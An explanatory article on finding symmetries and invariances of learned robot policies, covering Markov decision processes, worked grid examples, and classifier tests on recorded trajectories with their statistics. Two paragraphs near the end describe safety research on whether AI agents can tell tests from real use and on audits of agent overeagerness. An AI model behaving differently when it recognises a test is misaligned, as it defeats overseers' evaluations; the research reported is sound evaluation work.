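# Finding the invariances of learned policies and using them to interpret behaviour

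## What it means for a policy to be invariant

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that determines what an agent does next from what it observes. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but increasingly they train it by trial and error or on recorded demonstrations. The result is usually a neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for its actions from its parameters. An invariance of a policy is a change to its situation that does not affect its output. For example, a controller is invariant to wall colour if it steers a robot arm in exactly the same way whether the wall behind the arm is white or green. A list of these invariances can help explain a policy's behaviour without decoding the network. This approach rests on the theory of Markov decision processes, which describe the agent's problem, and on the mathematics of symmetry.

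### An arm, a ball and a target

D'Alonzo and Russell (2022), in *Symmetry Detection in Trajectory Data for More Meaningful Reinforcement Learning Representations*, worked with a simulated robot arm that has to push a ball to a target inside a square, walled pen. The state of the arm and its surroundings at each moment consists of 14 numbers: the positions, orientations and velocities of the ball and of the parts of the arm, plus the position of the target. The controller responds to each state with an action, a command to the motors. A reward scores each step, and could rise as the ball gets nearer to the target. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, and sometimes actions, from one complete run.

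The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a horizon, the number of steps in a run. Many authors replace the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the arm reached that state.

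A policy π determines how the agent acts. A deterministic policy assigns one action π(s) to each state s, while a stochastic policy gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total reward.

### Same output or matching output

Let g stand for a transformation of the scene, gs for the transformed state and ga for the corresponding action. A policy is invariant under g if, for every state s,

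π(gs) = π(s),

and equivariant if

π(gs) = g π(s).

For a stochastic policy, equivariance means π(ga | gs) = π(a | s). Invariance is the special case in which the transformation leaves actions unchanged, so ga = a.

Repainting the wall changes the controller's observations but has no corresponding transformation of its motor commands. Mirroring the scene transforms both. If the pen is reflected about a line through the arm's base, a ball on the left moves to the right. A controller invariant to the reflection would still sweep left and miss the ball. A sensible controller is equivariant, meaning that its action is reflected along with the scene, so it sweeps right.

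Working out gs and ga takes care because a mirror affects physical quantities in different ways. According to *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a velocity or a force reflects like an arrow, an angular velocity picks up an extra change of sign, and time and temperature stay the same. For a cart that balances a pole, the mirror reverses the signs of the pole's angle and angular velocity and of the cart's velocity, and the force on the cart has to reverse with them. A single action can also have some components that change and others that don't. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) considers rotations of a tabletop scene around a gripper. The command to the gripper covers its opening, horizontal displacement, change of height and change of orientation, and only the horizontal displacement turns with the scene.

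A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and any sequence of members. The orbit of a state is the set of all states that the group's members produce from it. The mirror and the do-nothing transformation form a group of two, because mirroring twice restores the scene. The body of the Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot, has a larger group of eight transformations, which *Morphological Symmetries in Robotics* (Ordoñez Apraez, Turrisi and colleagues, 2024) builds from three reflections and their combinations.

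### Why a good controller follows the mirror and ignores the wall

An environment symmetry is a transformation that leaves the dynamics and the rewards unchanged:

p(gs′ | gs, ga) = p(s′ | s, a) and r(gs, ga) = r(s, a).

Mirror reflection is a symmetry of the task for an idealised arm in a square pen, provided the reward depends only on the distance between ball and target. Every course of action then has a mirror image in the mirrored scene, with the same probabilities and the same rewards at each step. The highest total reward the arm can expect is therefore the same from a scene s and its mirror image gs, and if a is the best action in s, the mirrored action ga is the best in gs. Ordoñez Apraez and colleagues give the everyday example of a walker who catches the right foot on an obstacle and should recover with the mirror image of the movement that would suit the left foot.

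Zhen and colleagues prove that an equivariant optimal policy exists, but not that every optimal policy is equivariant. Their proof uses the Bellman update, which re-estimates each state's value as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Mirroring the values before the update gives the same result as mirroring them afterwards. Since the update leaves the optimal values unchanged, it also leaves a mirrored copy of them unchanged. Only one set of values has this property, so the copy and the original must be identical.

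Wall colour is an example of a simpler pattern, bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. The actions need no relabelling. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) gives the formal definition. Two states that differ only in whether the pen is white or green are bisimilar, so a controller can ignore the colour without losing any reward.

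Trained policies do not always achieve this. *CUPID*, a method for choosing training demonstrations, was tested on a real robot arm that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally in the ordinary case and vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. In front of the white background, which was more common with horizontal pulling, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 runs, and *CUPID* (2025) reports 84% after the demonstrations were rebalanced.

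Newer policies succeed more often when the scenery changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the table and scene textures in a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 25.3%, while that of a variant, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97.1% to 92.4%. *EffectWAM* (2026) reaches 99.54% under the same benchmark's background changes. Success is an indirect measure of invariance, though, since a policy can move differently in front of a new background and still finish the task.

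### Four things that can have a symmetry

"The system is symmetric" can be a claim about the environment, the policy as a function, the distribution of recorded trajectories, or the network's internal representation, and these are separate claims.

The environment is symmetric where the two equations for p and r hold, which may be only part of it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) therefore checks each state-action pair separately, comparing the true rewards and dynamics with their average over the group. For example, a cable that drags on the arm only at the far left of its swing would break the mirror symmetry for wide swings but not for narrow ones.

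A policy can lack the symmetry of its task, because training can settle on any behaviour that earns enough reward, including a lopsided one. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) states that a trained policy faced with two mirrored goals tends to exploit the behaviour it learned for one of them. One of D'Alonzo and Russell's two trained pushers swung its arm counterclockwise more readily than clockwise, even though its pen was mirror-symmetric. Equivariance relates a policy's behaviour across pairs of situations, so no single movement has to look symmetric. A four-legged robot has to use its legs unevenly to climb a tall box, but it can still treat a box in front of it and a box behind it alike.

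Trajectories depend on where runs start as well as on the policy and environment, so an equivariant policy in a perfectly symmetric pen still produces lopsided trajectories if the ball always starts on the left. Policies that act alike can also differ in their internal representation, the pattern of activations inside the network, because many different patterns can produce the same actions. Halvagal and colleagues, for example, found two networks that both solved a maze but grouped its states differently.

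### A world of four squares

Halvagal and colleagues also give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent on a two-by-two grid can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It starts in the bottom-left square, s₁. The bottom-right square is s₂, the top-left is s₃, and the top-right is s₄, which holds the only reward. A learner that treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others has 4 × 4 = 16 values to estimate.

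Reflecting the grid about the diagonal from s₁ to s₄ swaps s₂ and s₃ and leaves s₁ and s₄ in place. It also swaps up with right and down with left. Moving up from s₂ reaches the goal, and so does the reflected move, right from s₃. Every other state-action pair also matches its reflection, so the reflection is an environment symmetry, and the 16 state-action pairs reduce to eight.

| Where the agent stands | Moves that count as one | Result |
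|---|---|---|
| s₁ | up, right | a middle square |
| s₁ | down, left | no movement |
| s₂ or s₃ | up from s₂, right from s₃ | the goal |
| s₂ or s₃ | left from s₂, down from s₃ | back to s₁ |
| s₂ or s₃ | right from s₂, up from s₃ | no movement |
| s₂ or s₃ | down from s₂, left from s₃ | no movement |
| s₄ | down, left | a middle square |
| s₄ | up, right | no movement |

The smaller problem, with three states instead of four, is the quotient of the original. An agent can solve the quotient and translate the answer back to the original, where "go to the goal" means up in s₂ and right in s₃. Bisimulation cannot achieve this reduction because up leads to the goal from s₂ but into a wall from s₃, so the two states match only after the actions are relabelled.

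Q-learning estimates a value for each pair of state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026) show that the relevant size of a symmetric problem, for the training data Q-learning needs, is the number of orbits of these pairs, which is eight here. Mazouz and colleagues derive a bigger saving by dividing the number of states and the number of actions separately by the size of their orbits. That would leave four pairs in this grid, which is too few, because s₁ and s₄ are each alone in their orbits and no two actions in s₂ are equivalent.

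The start square also shows that an optimal policy need not be equivariant, which is why the theorem about optimal policies is worded carefully. From s₁, up and right are equally good. The reflection maps s₁ to itself and swaps the two actions, so a policy that always goes up from s₁, or always goes right, is optimal but not equivariant. To be equivariant, a policy must choose between them with equal probability. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) calls such states neutral and gives the example of a humanoid robot about to take its first step. A perfectly symmetric deterministic policy cannot lift one foot before the other, and could at most jump with both legs. When a tie occurs in two different states that mirror each other, a designer can require the policy to make mirrored choices in them, as *SWAP* (2026), a training method for robot parkour, does.

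Environment symmetry is easy to confuse with a looser relation, that the policy picks the same action in both states. In the grid, s₂ and s₃ are equivalent, yet the best action is up in one and right in the other. If the policy goes up from s₁, then s₁ and s₂ share an action, although one is two moves from the goal and the other is one move away. In their larger maze, Halvagal and colleagues found that 2.4% of all pairs of states were equivalent under environment symmetry and 30% shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared an action were equivalent. With only four actions, many unrelated states must share one. The formula π(gs) = π(s) requires only that the policy pick the same action in both states, so a policy's invariance to a change doesn't prove that the change is irrelevant to the task.

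### What engineers, operators and auditors look for

An engineer wants to know which symmetries the policy failed to learn, because each failure might be fixed with mirrored training data, an equivariant network, or, as with the bookshelf, a better balance of demonstrations. They also need to know whether the environment has the symmetry. If it does not, assuming the symmetry introduces an error at each step, and *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* shows that repeated updates can amplify the error by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99.

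D'Alonzo and Russell have in mind an operator who has had minimal training on the system and must make decisions while it runs. This operator benefits from knowing which situations the arm handles alike, and where it behaves asymmetrically even though the scene is symmetric. For example, an operator who knows that the arm tends to swing counterclockwise knows which side to keep clear.

Auditors have a harder job because the success score, the figure usually reported, hides what they are looking for. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboPRO* that a robot that knocks over other objects while completing the task still earns a perfect score, and that the score does not reveal what causes failures. Fei and colleagues found models whose success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose. They also found an unwanted invariance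 to the written instruction. With the instruction blanked out, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one set of tasks, and when they changed the instruction to name a different object, the models tended to keep handling the original one.

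## Running the classifier test on recorded trajectories

Auditors and operators often have only a log of past runs. D'Alonzo and Russell designed their symmetry test for this situation. It uses only recorded trajectories and requires no access to the network's parameters or control of the robot. If mirroring is a symmetry of the recorded behaviour, the system is as likely to produce the mirrored version of a run as the original, so no classifier can do better than chance at telling originals from mirrored copies. If a classifier does better than chance, mirroring is not a symmetry of the recorded behaviour.

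### From a log to an accuracy figure

The analyst starts with a set of trajectories and chooses one candidate transformation, such as a quarter turn of the whole scene. A turn needs a centre, so the analyst also has to choose a coordinate frame. Suppose the arm's base stands in the middle of the square pen. A quarter turn about an origin at the base leaves the base and the walls where they were, but if the origin were at a corner, the turn would move the pen into the empty space next to it and put every trajectory outside the original walls.

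The transformation has to cover every recorded quantity that has a place or a direction in the scene, which for the pusher means the ball, the arm and the target. Geometry determines how each one changes:

| Recorded quantity | Quarter turn counterclockwise | Left-right mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Position (x, y) of the ball, the target or a part of the arm | (−y, x) | (−x, y) |
| Velocity (u, v) | (−v, u) | (−u, v) |
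| Orientation θ relative to the pen | θ + 90° | 180° − θ |
| Angle between two segments of the arm | unchanged | sign reversed |
| Angular velocity | unchanged | sign reversed |

The analyst then labels the original trajectories 0 and the transformed ones 1, trains the discriminator on part of the data to predict the labels, and measures its accuracy on the rest. At 50% accuracy, the discriminator does no better than chance at separating transformed trajectories from originals, and at 100% it classifies every trajectory correctly. The analyst trains a separate discriminator for each candidate transformation, so the result is a list of transformations with their discriminators' accuracies. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the same steps as a general method for comparing any two samples.

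D'Alonzo and Russell's discriminator is a small recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, so it can handle runs of different lengths and pick up patterns that develop over many steps, such as the arm circling behind the ball before it pushes. At each step, an encoder compresses the recorded state to 8 numbers and passes them to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has a memory of 32 numbers. The GRU computes a candidate for its new memory, h̃, and blends it with the old memory:

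hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

The network computes the weights zₜ, which lie between 0 and 1, from the new input and the old memory. The GRU keeps what it has stored where a weight is near 0 and overwrites it where a weight is near 1. A final layer turns the memory into a single output, which determines the label. If the encoder is a single layer, the network has only about 4,000 parameters for the pusher's 14 numbers, so training a new one for every candidate takes little compute.

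An analyst can also test a whole group of transformations at once. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) do this in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* to measure how far any dataset departs from symmetry. They apply a randomly chosen member of the group to each copy and train a single classifier. The group includes the do-nothing transformation, so some copies are unaltered, which limits the accuracy of even a perfect classifier. With the four quarter turns, one copy in four is unaltered. Copies make up half the data, so the classifier must get one item in eight wrong, and its accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%. Lawrence and colleagues came close to this limit on pictures of handwritten digits, which nearly always appear upright. D'Alonzo and Russell's version takes longer, but it shows which transformation fails.

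### What spoils the test

If the ball always starts on the left, the discriminator can recognise every mirrored copy from its first frame, whatever the policy does next. The distribution of start states therefore needs to be symmetric under the candidate transformation. In a simulator, the analyst can place the ball and the target at random across the pen. With an existing log, they can discard runs until the starting positions balance, or at least measure how well the starting positions alone distinguish the originals from the copies. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, advise brain-imaging researchers to run their main analysis on the design of the experiment as well as on its results. For trajectories, this would mean training the same discriminator on the start states alone. If it beats chance, the start states are not symmetric.

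Recording conventions can have the same effect. Lawrence and colleagues found that a classifier could tell original molecules from randomly rotated ones with 98.3% accuracy in QM9, a standard chemistry dataset. Molecules have no preferred orientation in nature, but the software that generated these has default options that align them. In another dataset, which lists the atoms of crystals as text, a classifier recognised shuffled lists with 95% accuracy, probably because the originals followed ordering conventions. Similarly, if a robot's logging software always lists the nearest object first, a transformation that reorders the objects will fail the test whatever the policy does.

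When mirroring a run, the analyst must also mirror the target, which is easy to forget because it doesn't move. Suppose the arm pushes the ball to a target on the right. If the analyst mirrors only the arm and the ball, the copy shows the arm pushing the ball to an empty spot on the left. With any competent policy, a discriminator would then score far above chance just by checking whether the ball ends up at the target, and an analyst who misread the result would conclude that the policy was asymmetric. Similarly, if the analyst rotates a drone but not the wind, a drone that leaned into a westerly wind leans the wrong way in the copy.

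Smaller mistakes in the transformation also make copies distinguishable from the originals. If the log records orientations between −180° and 180°, adding 90° without wrapping the result produces values up to 270°, which occur only in copies. A quick check is to apply the transformation until it should return the original numbers, four times for a quarter turn or twice for a mirror, and compare the result with the originals. This catches the unwrapped angle but not the forgotten target, because a target that never moves also matches its original position after two reflections.

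A less obvious problem arises when a trajectory and its transformed copy end up on opposite sides of the split between training and test data. Suppose only one run lasted 137 steps. Its mirrored copy also lasts 137 steps, so if the original is in the training data, the network can memorise that 137-step runs are originals and then mislabel the copy in the test data. With many such pairs, accuracy can fall below 50%, or it can drop close to 50% and hide a real asymmetry.

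Görgen and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem. In their imaginary brain-imaging experiment, a participant goes through conditions A and B in each of four runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. The measurement depends only on the order, and is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for the other. A's values are 10, 10, 20, 20 and B's are 20, 20, 10, 10, so the conditions don't differ on average. A classifier is trained on three runs and tested on the fourth. If the test run has A at 10 and B at 20, the training runs have A at 10, 20, 20 and B at 20, 10, 10. The classifier learns that high values mean A and gets both test items wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so its accuracy is 0%. A t-test on the same numbers correctly finds no difference, which is why Görgen and colleagues insist on using the same method for the control as for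 the main analysis.

Lawrence and colleagues avoid the problem by first splitting the data into training and test sets, then transforming a random half of the items in each set and leaving the rest unchanged. Each item then appears in only one version, which halves the number of examples in each class. They also checked the procedure on data where they knew the answer. The classifier scored 50.0% on molecules they had already rotated at random and 99.9% on molecules they had deliberately aligned. An analyst with a log of trajectories can run both checks before testing the candidates of interest.

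### The pusher and its counterclockwise arm

D'Alonzo and Russell recorded the pusher under three policies: one that chose its actions at random, and two trained ones. The discriminators' accuracies were as follows:

| Candidate transformation | Random policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° rotation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 180° rotation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120° rotation | 60% | 78% | 64% |
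| Reflections | 50% | 55% and 56% | 50% |

Rotating a square pen by 90° or 180° leaves it unchanged, and the discriminators could not detect these rotations under any policy. A 120° rotation leaves the square tilted by 30°, so it can't be a symmetry of the pen. It serves as a positive control, a rotation the discriminators should detect, and they detected it for all three policies.

It did so by modest margins, though, possibly because of the pen's geometry. About 15% of the tilted pen's area lies outside the original walls, in the four corners. A discriminator can identify a copy if the ball or the arm enters one of these corners, but a run that stays near the middle looks ordinary after the turn. If the corners were the only clue, a discriminator would correctly label every original and every copy that enters a corner. An accuracy of 60% would then mean that about 20% of the copies entered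 a corner, and Policy 1's 78% would mean that 56% did. The trained policies may score higher than the random one because they push the ball to targets all over the pen. The random policy also serves as a baseline for the symmetries of the pen itself.

Both trained policies had the same sort of pen, but only Policy 1's recordings changed detectably when reflected. D'Alonzo and Russell attribute this to a preference for moving the arm counterclockwise. The results fit this explanation, because a counterclockwise sweep stays counterclockwise after a quarter or half turn but becomes clockwise when reflected. A policy with this preference therefore passes both rotation tests and fails the reflection tests.

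If each run sweeps clearly in one direction, and that direction is the only difference between originals and copies, a discriminator does best by calling every counterclockwise run an original. Its accuracy then equals the share of original runs that sweep counterclockwise. Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 55% or 56% means that Policy 1 chose counterclockwise about 11 times in 20, only a slight preference. Whether so small an excess over 50% could be luck depends on the number of held-out trajectories. A test of all eight symmetries of the square at once, like that of Lawrence and colleagues, could easily have missed the preference. Half of the copies would be rotated versions that look just like originals, which would shrink the excess to about three points.

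D'Alonzo and Russell already knew about the bias from watching the policy, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a known habit. It doesn't show that someone who had never seen the arm move would have found the right explanation, because an accuracy of 55% doesn't indicate which differences the discriminator used to identify the copies. Left-right differences in the arm's speed, or in how close it comes to the walls, could produce the same accuracy. An analyst could narrow down the explanation by training further discriminators on a few variables at a time. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) uses this method to find out why a classifier can tell simulated fruit flies from real ones, and finds that velocities distinguish them more than poses do. For the pusher, an analyst could train one discriminator on the arm's angular velocity and another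 on the ball's position, and see which of them still beats chance.

More recent robots have shown similar habits, which their developers found by other means. The humanoid in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) came to rely mainly on one foot. When the ball was on the other side, it first walked around the ball to line itself up, which took longer. The developers fixed this by computing the policy's action in the mirrored scene during training, mirroring that action back, and penalising the squared difference between it and the action in the original scene. *RoboSTD* (2026) measures a preference for the right-hand side in a pretrained two-armed robot policy. On three simulated tasks, the right arm succeeded 85.3% of the time and the left arm 57.0%. These three tasks had the largest gaps out of ten, so the typical gap is smaller. Comparing success rates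 by side quickly shows which side is weaker, but the developer has to think of comparing left with right. A discriminator needs a candidate transformation, but the developer doesn't have to guess which behaviour will differ.

Two policies trained the same way can have different habits. In *From Vision to Decision* (2026), a simulated robot that had learned to navigate by reinforcement learning received a list of three targets and should have gone to the closest. Instead, it favoured one position in the list, and which position seemed to depend only on the network's random initialisation. Reordering the list is a candidate transformation, and a discriminator trained on reordered recordings could detect this preference, provided that the order in the log was random to begin with.

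### A drone in wind

D'Alonzo and Russell's other experiment used a simulated drone flying in wind. The discriminator was 48% and 49% accurate at separating flights rotated about the vertical axis from the original ones, as close to chance as for the pusher's quarter turns. Flying in a north wind is the same problem as flying in an east wind, rotated by 90°.

Reflecting the flights vertically, so that up became down, gave 99% and 100%. This is because of gravity: an unpowered drone accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, but in the reflected recording it accelerates upwards at the same rate. Drones also need thrust to hold their height, so the reflection reverses the relation between motor commands and movement as well. These asymmetries come from the physics, so a discriminator could detect them however evenly the policy treated climbing and descending. It is better to reflect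 about the height where the drone starts than about the ground, which would put every copy underground and give 100% for that reason alone.

### Trajectory discriminators on robots and agents since 2022

When a robot's state is a short list of positions and velocities, basic geometry is enough to write down the transformation. This is much harder when the robot's input is a camera image. If someone turns a drawer on a table, the robot has to pull in a different direction, but a fixed camera's new image is not a rotated version of the old one. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to learn the transformation from single steps, each consisting of a camera image, the robot's command, the next image and the reward. The network transforms the images and the command together and leaves the reward unchanged, while a discriminator learns to tell the transformed steps from the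 original ones. The two train against each other until the discriminator does badly. D'Alonzo and Russell fix the transformation and measure how well the discriminator does, whereas *MIRROR* uses the discriminator's success to correct the transformation. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (2023) had earlier applied the same idea to simulated trajectories of two bodies.

A transformation that does nothing fools any discriminator, so Liu and colleagues penalise it. They also penalise transformations that do not combine as rotations should, because it isn't enough that a turn by 0° changes nothing and that turning back undoes a turn. They give the example of a rule that adds sin θ to a number for a turn by θ. This rule meets both conditions, but two quarter turns add 2 while a single half turn adds nothing.

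The discriminator was essential, because without it the mismatch between transformed and original data rose from 0.157 to 1.701 on their measure. They then built the learned rotations into a policy for four simulated tabletop tasks. The policy computes an action for each of 16 transformed versions of the scene, maps the actions back and averages them. Average success rose from 80.5% to 85.1%, whereas a version with hand-designed transformations reached 79.3%. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and the success rate for opening a drawer hardly improved (71.4% to 71.7%). On a real arm, a version trained in simulation on height maps instead of colour images succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts.

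The start-state problem takes a new form in Liu and colleagues' method. If every recorded scene has the same orientation, no recording resembles a turned scene, and the learned transformation may shrink towards leaving scenes unchanged. The transformation is also trained to make these particular recordings look symmetric, so if it is used in D'Alonzo and Russell's test, 50% accuracy on the same recordings is no evidence about the policy. Recordings of a different policy, in the same scenes and from the same camera, would make a fairer test.

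Other work assumes the symmetry without testing it. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) teaches teams of robots from expert demonstrations, using a discriminator that learns to separate the experts' behaviour from the learners'. It adds transformed copies of the demonstrations to the expert data, so the learners are rewarded for an expert's move in any orientation. This helps when demonstrations are scarce, but if the experts had a preference like Policy 1's, the copies would average it out of the data before anyone noticed it.

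Most other trajectory discriminators use the same methods to compare real behaviour with simulated behaviour, and a score near 0.5 still means that the discriminator cannot tell the two apart. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains simulated drivers for traffic models, and its discriminator scores how realistic each driver looks at each moment. In the successful drives the paper illustrates, the scores stay close to 0.5. They dip slightly for a car that turns at a junction where the recorded driver went straight on, probably because the details of its motion were less likely.

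The fly simulations in *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* show that a discriminator's result depends on its input. The main model reproduces several behaviours at nearly the right rate. For example, its flies extend a wing in courtship 7% of the time, against 6% for real flies. A discriminator can still distinguish them from real flies. Yet the variant whose velocities were hardest to distinguish from real ones produced unrealistic poses and flies that escaped from the arena. A classifier that receives only single-frame velocities cannot detect that a fly has left. A symmetry test on incomplete recordings has the same weakness, because 50% accuracy is evidence only about the logged variables.

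For software agents, the recording is a transcript of messages, commands and results. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) trains a classifier on 97 people and eight AI models to tell the two apart by how they go about a task. The classifier mistook 44% of runs by Centaur, a model trained on a large body of human choices, for human ones, and no more than 20% of any other model's runs. Centaur had an advantage because the classifier had trained on the leading commercial agents but not on Centaur. But Centaur's behaviour was also closest to people's on a measure that doesn't involve the classifier, with an average distance of 0.44 against 1.07 or more for the commercial agents.

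Safety researchers use a similar comparison to find out whether their tests of AI agents look like real use, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The discriminator is usually another language model, which reads two transcripts and picks the real one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), one agent worked in a real environment and the other in a simulated one, where a language model made up the results of its commands. Both transcripts start with the same user message so that the discriminator can't use the task to tell them apart, which is also the reason for using symmetric start states with the pusher.

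*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) balances the material further. Its audits continue real sessions, and the judge compares each audit with a session from a separate set of 30 real ones. Ten of those 30 contain misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone doesn't show which transcript is the audit. The main measure is the difference between how often the audit is judged real and how often the session it continues is judged real. Some real sessions look less realistic than others, and without this baseline an audit would be marked down for an odd beginning that came from the real session.

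## Reading the classifier's accuracy

D'Alonzo and Russell count a transformation as a symmetry if the discriminator's accuracy on the test set is "near 50 percent", but they don't specify how near. The right threshold depends on the number of test trajectories, the quality of the discriminator and the transformation itself. For example, an accuracy of 55% can be due to chance if the test set is small, but can be strong evidence of an asymmetry if it is large.

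### Luck and the size of the test set

Lopez-Paz and Oquab, in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the accuracy into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the originals and the transformed copies come from the same distribution. If so, the number of correct answers among n test examples behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. For large n the accuracy is then roughly normal with mean 1/2 and standard error 1/(2√n), which is the typical size of a chance deviation. With 200 test trajectories the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. With 2,000 it is 1.1 points, and 55% is 4.5 standard errors above chance.

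The analyst converts this distance into a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce an accuracy at least this high. It is about 8% in the smaller experiment and about four in a million in the larger one. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5%. At the 5% level, the accuracy threshold is 55.8% for 200 test trajectories and 51.8% for 2,000.

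The power of the test is the probability that it detects a difference that is really there. Suppose the discriminator's true accuracy, the one it would reach on an unlimited test set, is 1/2 + ε. The measured accuracy varies around this value with variance (1/4 − ε²)/n, and the test succeeds if it lands above the threshold 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z is 1.645 for a significance level of 5%. The probability of this is

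power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula gives these values at the 5% level:

| True accuracy | 200 test trajectories | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9% | 23% | 88% |
| 52% | 14% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 41% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Halving the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50% roughly quadruples the number of test trajectories needed to detect a difference. An 80% chance of detection requires about 620 trajectories if the true accuracy is 55%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%. Large differences require far fewer. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a small network to tell apart machine-learning articles on different subjects, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With between 138 and 394 test articles, it detected the difference in essentially all of 500 trials for each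 of five pairs of subjects.

An analyst with a fixed log also has to decide how to divide it between training and testing. More training data makes the discriminator better, which raises ε, but leaves a smaller test set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a simple classifier needs less training data, which leaves more for testing, while a flexible one can find subtler patterns.

Every accuracy should therefore be reported with the number of test trajectories. Tombs and Lester (2021), in *A method to challenge symmetries in data with self-supervised learning*, ask for the same with their own score, which they designed for physics data. The score is the average logarithm of the probability their classifier gives the correct label, minus the logarithm of 1/2, the probability a classifier that assumed symmetry would give. A classifier that is always 55% confident and is right 55% of the time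 scores 0.005 whatever the size of the test set. Multiplying the score by the number of test trajectories gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the classifier and symmetry. With 200 test trajectories, the data favour the classifier by less than 3 to 1, and with 2,000 by about 22,000 to 1.

The variance 1/(4n) covers only the random sampling of the test set. Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes the accuracy. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates the two sources of variation and recommends reporting the mean and spread over repeated training runs. The variation between training runs can be much larger than the variation from the test set. In one experiment, Lawrence and colleagues looked for a preferred orientation in small patches of ten points, cut from three-dimensional models of everyday objects.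 Over five runs the mean accuracy was 55.6% and the standard deviation 8.4 points, so a single run could easily have come out at chance or well above 60%.

A score far below 50% also needs an explanation. In D'Alonzo and Russell's drone experiment, the discriminator for rotations about the vertical axis scored 48% on 164,000 flights under a random policy. If they held out a fifth of the flights, 48% would be more than five standard errors below chance, too far to be luck. The cause could have been trajectories and their copies falling on opposite sides of the split, or a poor choice of classifier. According to *Extreme classification* (2026), the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, does worse than chance on average for some pairs of different distributions. A low score therefore does not prove symmetry.

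### What the best classifier could score

Suppose the analyst knew both distributions exactly. The best rule would be to call a run an original if it is more probable among the originals than among the copies. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives the error of this rule as a piece of mathematical folklore, which in terms of accuracy reads

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

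The formula follows in two steps. Let a classifier call a run an original whenever it belongs to some set A, and let P(A) and Q(A) be the shares of originals and copies in that set. The classifier is right about the originals inside A and the copies outside it, so with equally many of each its accuracy is

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

The best set A maximizes P(A) − Q(A), and this maximum is the total variation distance. For instance, if 55% of the pusher's original runs and 45% of the mirrored ones sweep counterclockwise, and the runs differ in no other way, the distance is 0.10 and the best accuracy is 55%.

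A trained discriminator may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy a gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance, TV ≥ 2a − 1. Ignoring sampling error, 60% accuracy shows that the distance is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% shows only that it is at least 0, so it doesn't establish that there is no difference. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) has this problem with software meant to recognise AI-written essays. Its argument requires the distance between students' writing and AI writing to be small, but, as the paper acknowledges, 50% accuracy is evidence of this only if the classifier is close to the best possible.

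*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) gives a simple example. Two round, bell-shaped clouds of points are identical except that one lies half a standard deviation to the right of the other. The best classifier separates them with a vertical line midway between their centres and is right 59.9% of the time. If training produces a horizontal line instead, the classifier uses only the vertical coordinate, which has the same distribution in both clouds. Its accuracy is then exactly 50%, and no amount of test data will raise it. Similarly, a discriminator that has learned to use only information about the ball would not detect an asymmetry in the arm.

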